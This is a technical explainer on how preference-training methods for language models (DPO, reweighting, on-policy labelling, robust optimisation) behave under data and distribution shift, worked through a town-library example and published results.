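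*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several 2024 papers that report such falls, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred response, as *PretrainRL* did, can prevent them. In the library example, the change would raise the combined loss from 2.30 to 2.89, so training would work against it.

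### When the policy cannot represent the preferences

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with unlimited labels, exact optimisation and a reference policy that covers every response. Their example has three responses and a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta$. We can think of $\theta$ as controlling how ornate the model's answers are.

| Response | True reward | Probability is proportional to |
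|---|---|---|
| Plain, gives 1987 | 3 | $e^{-\theta}$ |
| Ornate, gives "the late 1980s" | 2 | $e^{\theta}$ |
| In between, gives 1985 | 1 | 1 |

The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three answers equally likely. Suppose nearly all the labelled pairs compare the ornate answer with the in-between one. Labellers correctly prefer the ornate answer, and DPO fits their choices by raising $\theta$ to $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the ornate answer's probability rises to 67% and the best answer's falls from 33% to 9%. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with accurate rewards would have lowered $\theta$ and given the best answer a probability of 66%.

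No policy in this family can match all three rewards, so DPO finds the closest fit, and the mix of comparisons determines which fit is closest. The theorems that equate DPO with RLHF rule out this problem by assuming that the model can represent the right policy. Covering every response does not prevent it, since the starting policy already gives each one a third of the probability. But the comparisons here are extremely unbalanced. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would move in the right direction and give the best answer about 48% of the probability. The example shows that developers need to consider which responses they compare, as well as which ones appear in the data.

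The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable score to each labelled response and allows only adjustments that would leave the RLHF solution approximately unchanged. In the example, the rewards 3, 2 and 1 split into two parts. The policy can represent the first part (0.5, −0.5 and 0) and the extra scores absorb the rest (2.5, 2.5 and 1), so the policy learns to be plainer.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general preference data and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. General preference data is unlikely to contain the answers to these questions, so the gain probably comes from better use of what the model already knew, or from answering in the expected format.

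### Reweighting old labels

Developers can adapt old labels to a new policy without collecting more. *Importance weighting* multiplies each pair's loss by how much likelier the current policy is than the original one to produce both responses:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example of the overrated phrase, a pair with the phrase in only one response gets a weight of about 23, and a pair without it gets 0.42. Pairs of the first kind then make up 46% of the total weight, the same as their share among the new policy's own pairs.

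Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to retrain the reward model partway through reinforcement learning. They argue that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere, when trained on the original model's responses, will be most accurate where those responses are common, however many labels there are. Reweighting shifts its accuracy to the responses the policy now produces.

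Reweighting does not correct an unlucky sample. If the phrase won seven of its eight comparisons by chance, reweighting makes the reward model rely more on those eight, and the estimated gap remains 1.95. By a standard rule of thumb, 10,000 pairs weighted this way also carry only about as much information as 60 unweighted pairs (10,000/13.1²). Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 23 into 1.003 and even a weight of $e^{100}$ into only 1.11.

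They tested the method on summarising forum posts, using a gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with their method. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was 64.9% with GRPO and 79.8% with their method. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at 3 to 4 points.

Their method also resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy at each stage. Separate single runs with the smaller model show how much this matters.

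| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with part of the optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The other 1.1 points from the two-stage method could easily be chance, since results in the main experiment typically varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. With weights this flat, it is unclear how much the reweighting contributed. Moving the reference can also amplify the reward model's errors. If the same error persists, two stages at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one at β = 0.25, and the share of responses with the overrated phrase rises from 36% to 97%. In these experiments, the reward model must have been accurate enough for the extra freedom to help. Weakening the original KL penalty alone did not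 match the full method.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same weights to DPO but cap their size. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but it is clear from the text that they mean the smaller.) In the library example, 1987 fell to half its original probability and 1985 to a twentieth, so their pair would now have a weight of 0.025. Training on the pair almost stops before it pushes either answer down much further. This keeps the policy closer to its starting point but does not restore the probability that 1987 has already lost.

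With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), ordinary DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the summarisation data and then declined, while the weighted version kept improving or levelled off. Gains elsewhere were modest. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

### Pessimism about rare responses

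Another approach is to distrust high scores that rest on few labels. When the phrase won seven of eight comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap was about 1.07. Subtracting two standard errors from 1.95 gives −0.19, so a policy trained on this pessimistic score would use the phrase slightly less often. A response that won 7,000 of 8,000 comparisons would keep almost all of its score.

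Calculating such errors for every response a language model could write is impractical, so some methods instead penalise large increases in probability more heavily. χPO, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This makes little difference for small changes, but it greatly increases the penalty for raising a response's probability many times over. At β = 0.5, the overrated phrase would grow from 1% to only 3.7%, but so would a correct answer that started at 1% and deserved the extra 2 points. The protection against lucky errors therefore also limits how much the model can learn from a good label for a rare fact.

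*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that staying close to the starting model is not enough if the labelled responses came from another model. In one example, the starting model gives three responses equal probability. The labels cover a good response well, but a poor one appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. The poorer response wins such a comparison 27% of the time if the two responses' rewards differ by 1. DPO fits the label by favouring the poor response.

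In some cases of this kind, DPO provably loses more than 0.15 points of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. This holds for any penalty strength β and any dataset of at least two pairs. χPO has the same problem when β is at most one third. Its guarantee assumes that the labelled responses came from the starting model, so this result does not contradict it.

Training can also make the model worse if a good response that the starting model already favours loses its only comparison. Adding a supervised loss on preferred responses does not prevent this, because the good response was the rejected one.

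Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, optimises against unfavourable reward functions and gradually changes the labels of untrustworthy pairs until they stop affecting the policy. Across four training set-ups, its largest gains over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a judge compares responses.

Evidence for χPO is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it avoided over-optimisation under a weak penalty and beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, 6.9% to 5.8%. On the dialogue dataset, its win rate was lower than DPO's, 67.2% to 71.1%.

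### Labelling the current model's responses

The most direct remedy is to collect on-policy data by labelling new pairs from the current model in each round, as online DPO does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can need far fewer labels than a fixed dataset. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the best policy, so its responses are more informative about that policy. The next batch therefore gives a more accurate update, and so on. The researchers call this *coverage improvement*.

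Let $R$ be how far the best policy's parameters may lie from the starting ones, and $\varepsilon$ the error the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed in the worst case is

$$\text{fixed pairs: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If $C$ is 1,000, $R$ is 7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these come to 100,000 and 4,900. Here $C$ measures coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under each policy, rather than by the mean squared ratio above. It can be much smaller than one would expect from the probability ratios.

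The theorem assumes that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of known features, that the best policy belongs to this family, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for the true rewards. It also requires every batch to exceed a minimum size that grows with $C$. On-policy sampling therefore does not remove the initial difficulty of finding good responses that the starting model rarely produces. A related theorem avoids the dependence on $C$ with a method that draws half of each batch from a designed set of prompts and responses, and needs only two rounds. As described, designing that set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper's experiments do not test this method.

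The team did test ordinary on-policy DPO, using a small Pythia model trained on summaries. Its win rate kept rising over five rounds, while a model that made five passes over the first round's pairs stopped improving after one pass and then declined. However, the on-policy model received new labels in every round, so it had about five times as many in total. These were cheap because a reward model supplied them, but the comparison would favour on-policy training less if people had done the labelling.

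They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat, again with labels from a reward model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs, three passes | 41.3% | 57.2% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% | 54.9% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% | 55.5% |

On-policy training scored higher than DPO on fixed pairs on the general preference benchmark, but 1.6 points lower on the benchmark about common misconceptions. That gap is small and may not be meaningful. Still, training on fresh samples can make responses more popular without necessarily making them more truthful.

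Kim and colleagues also tested REBEL, a method that updates its reference policy every round while training on the same reward. In theory, repeated rounds push all the probability onto the highest-scoring response. REBEL's score on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted the reward that the policy had already absorbed in earlier rounds, the score kept rising, to 44.1%.

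### Fresh samples need accurate labels

New samples would correct the phrase's inflated score if people judged them accurately. Of 1,000 pairs from the model trained at β = 0.5, about 460 have the phrase in only one response. Labellers who are indifferent to the phrase will choose that response about half the time, so the estimated score gap will be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.09. But if the faulty reward model labels the pairs, it will choose the response with the phrase 88% of the time, and far more data will then support the same error. Kim and colleagues state that if the labeller is inexact, training converges to the labeller's preferences.

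Ackermann and colleagues tested RLP-SPG, a method that samples new responses, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. It scored lower than PPO in three of the four tests that included both, for example 72.8% against 80.5% for a Qwen model on summaries. The researchers found no public code for RLP-SPG and wrote their own version, so this is limited evidence against the method. Still, the results show that training with new samples and synthetic labels can do worse than training with the original human-style labels alone.

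In the library example, on-policy sampling helps a labeller who has the council report. If training suppresses the answer 1985 and the model switches to 1984, the new pairs will contain 1984. The labeller can then reject that answer too, but would have no basis for doing so without the report.

Labellers may also become less accurate as the policy changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people made more mistakes when judging a model's responses after the model had trained on human approval. A developer who measures label accuracy only in the first round could therefore overestimate it in later rounds.

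## When the prompts or the subject matter change

A model also goes beyond its labelled data when users ask about something new. A developer might label answers about the history of town libraries, then release the model to people who ask about medicines, or who ask about the same libraries years later. This shift comes from the prompts or the subject matter, so it can happen even if training barely changes the policy. Neither labelling fresh responses to the old prompts nor collecting more labels from the old source fixes it.

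### New prompts, unreliable cues and outdated labels

A reward model's accuracy can fall when only the prompts change. Suppose it picks the better-supported answer in 90% of pairs about local history and 60% of pairs about medicines. If 2% of prompts are about medicines and the rest are about local history, its overall accuracy is 89.4%. If the share about medicines rises to 40%, its accuracy falls to 78%, although the reward model and the right answers are the same.

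In other cases, the relation between style and accuracy changes. An exact date in an answer about a well-documented town usually comes from a record, so a reward model that learns to favour exact dates works well. The same model will favour errors when the questions are about obscure towns, because most exact dates are then guesses and the accurate answer is often vaguer, such as "in the late 1980s".

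The correct label can also change. Suppose labellers in 2024 rightly preferred "The library opens on Sundays" to "The library is closed on Sundays". If the council ends Sunday opening in 2026, labellers should then prefer the second answer.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the distribution of labelled pairs as a product, which helps to separate these cases:

$$P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

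Here $s$ records which of the two responses is better. New topics change $P(x)$, and the end of Sunday opening changes $P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2)$. The relation between style and accuracy depends on which true and false responses appear together. It can therefore change when the middle factor, $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$, changes, or when new prompts lead to different kinds of response.

### Training on biographies and testing on other subjects

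In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether factuality training on one subject helps with others. They sampled biographies of famous people from two Llama chat models, ranked them by FActScore, and trained each model on about 2,700 of its own preference pairs, using DPO and four related methods.

The tests covered new biographies, open-ended questions from FAVA, short questions about people, and questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The table gives FActScore for the two long-form tests and accuracy for the other two, averaged over the five methods. "Atomic pairs" are the remedy the team proposes.

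| Model and training | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, biography pairs | 86.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, biography and atomic pairs | 87.9 | 64.9 | 35.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, biography pairs | 88.4 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 67.7 |
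| Llama 3 8B, biography and atomic pairs | 87.7 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 76.6 |

Training on biography pairs improved biographies and, slightly, FAVA answers, but made both models worse at short questions. On the false-premise test, Llama 2 gained 14.5 points and Llama 3 lost 19.9. The worst result was for Llama 3 trained with a method called RSO. Its average over all four tests fell by 8.5 points even though it improved on biographies, and its false-premise score fell by 35.7 points. The long-form tests had only 44 biographies and 100 FAVA prompts, so small differences there may not mean much.

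### Too little learning or the wrong features

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. In *under-alignment*, training is too superficial to change the model's behaviour on new subjects. In *over-alignment*, the model learns spurious features from the biographies and applies them elsewhere, for instance by writing vague praise when the user wants a specific fact.

To choose between them, the team gave the untrained model the text before each token in a trained model's response, and counted the token as shifted if the untrained model ranked it lower than the trained model did. In Llama 2's responses, shifted tokens were roughly three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers. The team concluded that under-alignment was the main problem.

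They suspected that labels on whole biographies were too coarse to teach a model which facts were wrong. So they broke each biography into single facts and repeatedly asked the model whether each one was true. When the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong about a fact, they used a correct answer as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For the library, the question might be whether it reopened in 1985, with "false" preferred to "true". They added 2,063 of these *atomic preferences* to each model's biography pairs.

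They report an average improvement of 3.45%. In their table, the average over all tests, methods and models was 3.4 points higher than for the untrained models and 4.1 points higher than with biography pairs alone. But with Llama 3, atomic preferences lowered the FAVA score for all five methods, leaving their average below the untrained model's score. Most of Llama 3's improvement came from spotting false premises, which is close to judging whether a statement is true, so the model may simply have practised a similar task.

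A control experiment is consistent with this. The team replaced the atomic preferences with pairs built from quiz questions about the same celebrities. Llama 3 then scored higher on short questions (80.2%) but much lower on false premises (54.8%). Each addition seems to have helped most on the test it resembled.

The token analysis is also weak evidence for under-alignment. Changing a single token can turn 1987 into 1985, so a few shifted tokens can still make a response much less accurate. The analysis compared biographies with FAVA, where scores had barely moved, and did not examine the false-premise questions. On those, DPO lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 27 points, so at least 27% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training changed the model too little.

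Llama 2's accuracy on short questions fell sharply when the team increased the number of biography pairs. If the model had learned too little, more training data should have helped. The drop fits better with the model learning something unhelpful from the biographies, although it does not identify what.

A better experiment would use pairs of responses about a new subject that differ only in support or only in style. The developer would measure how much training changed the difference in log-probability between the two responses. These invented results show what each explanation predicts.

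| Explanation | Change in lead of supported over unsupported answer, same style | Change in lead of polished over plain answer, same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Too little learning | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong features | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Support transfers well | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The developer could then retrain on the same number of biography pairs, with style balanced between preferred and rejected responses. If spurious style features caused the problem, accuracy on the new subject should rise. If the model had learned too little, balancing would make little difference, and the developer would need finer labels or more subjects. This design is weak because someone has to guess which features to balance, and they might not think to test whether the model favours answers that name films, for example.

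### Does the training method matter?

Some evidence on general preferences suggests that DPO transfers less well than methods with a separate reward model. After DPO training, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, which can rank any two responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared its rankings with those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained each model, with 2 billion or 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets and tested it on five other datasets.

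On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments, so the two were about equal. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

These datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so the team also varied one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had a different model write new answers. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

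The difference affected further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using labels from either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. An explicit reward model probably gives better labels for unfamiliar prompts, but here it was only better at predicting preferences, so if people prefer polished errors, it will predict that preference more accurately too.

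Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared five methods on the same shift from Reddit summaries to news. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against a human-written one. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last two rows, the training data came from news articles, with labels described below.

| Training | Reddit | News |
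|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| DPO on Reddit pairs | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO on Reddit pairs | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO on Reddit pairs | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Supervised, pseudo-labelled news | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled news | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO generalises poorly because its win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit to news, compared with 4 for GRPO. They think the model overfitted to cues specific to Reddit, which is the wrong-features explanation again. But DPO's drop is large mainly because it did so well on Reddit. On news, the three methods finished within 2 points of one another.

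There is better evidence that DPO is unreliable. The researchers tested DPO with and without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and one version scored only 38.3% on news. Two other offline methods, KTO and ORPO, scored between 35.3% and 51.1%.

A small gap can also mean that training had little effect. With a different base model, OLMo 3 7B, DPO on Reddit pairs left both win rates at about 41%, close to where they began. The one-point gap is not evidence of robustness, because the model had not improved on Reddit either.

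On a second task, the researchers trained models on an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum. The gaps in win rate were mostly small, but reading the answers showed that some were written in an engineering style. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained at length how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The judge tended to rate such answers as helpful. It did not check facts, so a high score does not show that the explanation was correct.

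### Labels made by a larger model

The researchers created the pseudo-labels by having Llama 3.3 70B write a new summary of each news article. They marked this summary as preferred and the human-written one as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. Using these pairs produced the highest win rates on news, and a tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it.

The test favours this method because it also compares the model's summaries with ones written by people. The method trains the model to write like Llama 3.3 rather than like those people, which is what the judge rewards. The model improved quickly with little data, which suggests that much of what it learned was format and style.

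Pseudo-labels also made the model's summaries much less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured diversity as one minus their average similarity in meaning. Diversity was 0.23 for DPO on Reddit pairs and 0.06 to 0.07 for offline methods with pseudo-labels.

Less variety may be good in summaries, since the facts in the article are fixed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it reflects more consistent retrieval of facts, but it could equally reflect the same mistake repeated 16 times.

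### Factuality in and out of distribution

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured factuality separately from other qualities. They trained the original LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, then had Llama 3.1 70B judge whether each response was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. People agreed with the judge on 77.6% of these comparisons.

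With responses sampled at low temperature, factuality scores were 12.5 points (KTO) to 17.3 points (PPO) lower on AlpacaEval than on the training distribution. The score for supervised fine-tuning alone fell by 14.1 points. On a set of multi-step instructions, the scores hardly changed, though KTO's rose by 5.6 points. The change in scores therefore depended more on the test set than on the training method.

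Janiak and colleagues rate DPO and KTO as the most robust for factuality, which seems to conflict with the finding that DPO's implicit reward transfers poorly. Both can be true, since ranking other models' responses is a different task from writing good ones. The differences are also small compared with the judge's error rate, and a lower score on AlpacaEval might reflect better reference answers rather than worse answers from the models.

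### Training for the worst case

Pseudo-labelling needs data from the new subject. *Distributionally robust* training instead tries to prepare for a change in advance. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that users might bring, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a pair, such as the DPO loss. Suppose 90% of the labelled pairs are about local history and 10% about opening hours, and the developer expects these shares to move by up to 40 percentage points. The worst case is then an even split. Two candidate models might compare as follows.

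| | Loss on history | Loss on opening hours | Average now | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Ordinary training selects A, and robust training selects B. If users never change their habits, B has a higher average loss than A and the developer never needs its added protection.

The protection covers only changes inside $\mathcal{U}$. Here the worst case is chosen from different proportions of questions about history and opening hours, so the protection does not extend to questions about medicines, because a subject with no labelled examples cannot be given extra weight.

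Jian and Yang's method, TPO, allows three kinds of change at once, each within a limit the developer sets. The shares of different groups can change, the numerical representation of each prompt can move a short distance, and some preference labels can flip. The responses in each pair stay fixed, so the method does not directly cover a change in how true and false answers are paired.

The limit on labels has a simple effect. If a fraction $\rho$ of labels may flip, the worst-case loss for a pair with scaled DPO margin $M$ is

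$$-\log\sigma(M) + \rho\,\max(M, 0)$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this is lowest at $M = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the model's implied probability of preferring the labelled winner is $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.05$, the best margin is 2.94 and the probability is 95%. At $\rho = 0.5$ or more, the best margin is zero and the probability is 50%.

So this training never makes the model prefer the answer labelled as worse, however large $\rho$ is. If the library has stopped opening on Sundays, the method can reduce the model's confidence in the old answer but cannot supply the new one. The developer could set a higher $\rho$ for opening hours than for historical dates, provided someone knows which facts are likely to change.

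On a dataset of short texts about emotions, TPO improved on DPO by a few points. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy under all three changes together was 85.3%, compared with 82.6% for DPO, and accuracy on the worst group was 79.9%, compared with 76.4%. The changed prompts were the old ones with synonyms substituted, a much milder change than a new subject. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 37% with either method.

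The method also needs more computation. Before each update, it takes several gradient steps to find the most harmful small change to each prompt's representation. With three such steps, each update would need roughly four gradient calculations instead of one. Small groups are another difficulty. In Jian and Yang's theorem, the bound on the error in the learned weights shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples from that group.

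### When the worst case is a bad label

Worst-case training can concentrate on mistakes in the data. In a common version that limits the KL divergence from the training distribution, a pair with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. If $\lambda = 1$ and two pairs have losses of 3 and 0.5, the first gets 92% of their combined weight. Its loss may be higher because it is a difficult and useful example, or because a labeller clicked the wrong button.

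Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address this with DoRA, which multiplies each loss by a factor $h$ before finding the worst case:

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,h\,\ell/\lambda}\right]$$

Small classifiers set $h$ by estimating how closely an example's responses resemble the ones people preferred. If $h$ is 0.3 for the suspect pair and 1 for the other, the suspect pair's share of the update falls from 92% to 31%.

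DoRA assumes that developers know where each response came from and have trustworthy examples of good ones. In the experiments, the team trained the classifiers to tell chosen responses from the rest. If labellers chose polished answers, the classifiers can learn to recognise polish, and DoRA's factor $h$ will give more weight to polished examples. DoRA would need checked labels for $h$ to reflect factual support.

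DoRA's gains over ordinary training varied. On a dialogue dataset, it raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral 7B and from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the data mixed responses from several sources, it raised the win rate of another method, LIRE, much more, from 72.8% to 84.0% with Mistral. On another dataset, it slightly lowered the score of a version of DPO that ranks several responses at once. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preferred responses there came from several models, which breaks their assumption of a single good source. They tested a changing mix of human and synthetic responses, so it is unclear whether DoRA helps with new topics.

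### What a held-out test needs

Testing on a random tenth of the labelled pairs cannot reveal any of these changes, because that tenth comes from the same distribution as the rest. To test for new prompts, the developer has to keep whole topics, user groups or formats out of training, then report accuracy for each one separately. The developer should also run the same test on the model before preference training. In the summarisation study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit before any preference training, so a gap measured afterwards may not be caused by that training.

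The developer can detect a change in the relation between style and accuracy by building a grid like RM-Bench's, which varies style separately from correctness, for both the old subject and the new one. For obscure towns, the grid would pair a supported answer, such as "in the late 1980s", with an unsupported exact date. Without such pairs, a model that rewards exact dates can score well on famous towns while its errors on obscure ones go undetected.

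A test for outdated labels needs questions that each come with evidence from two dates and a label based on the more recent evidence, as well as questions whose answers have not changed. If a test contains 100 changed facts and 100 unchanged ones, a model that always gives the old answer and a model that always reverses it will both score 50%. Reporting separate scores for changed and unchanged facts distinguishes the two models. The developer should run the test both with and without the new document in the prompt, because a model may know only the old opening hours but still read the new ones correctly from the document. Training models to follow passages transferred only partly to prompts unlike those in the training data, so the developer should also test this skill on unfamiliar formats.

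These tests have to be fairly large. If accuracy is around 80% and each subject has 500 separate test pairs, the standard error of the difference between two subjects is about 2.5 points, so a real 3-point drop could easily go unnoticed. With 2,500 pairs per subject, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points.
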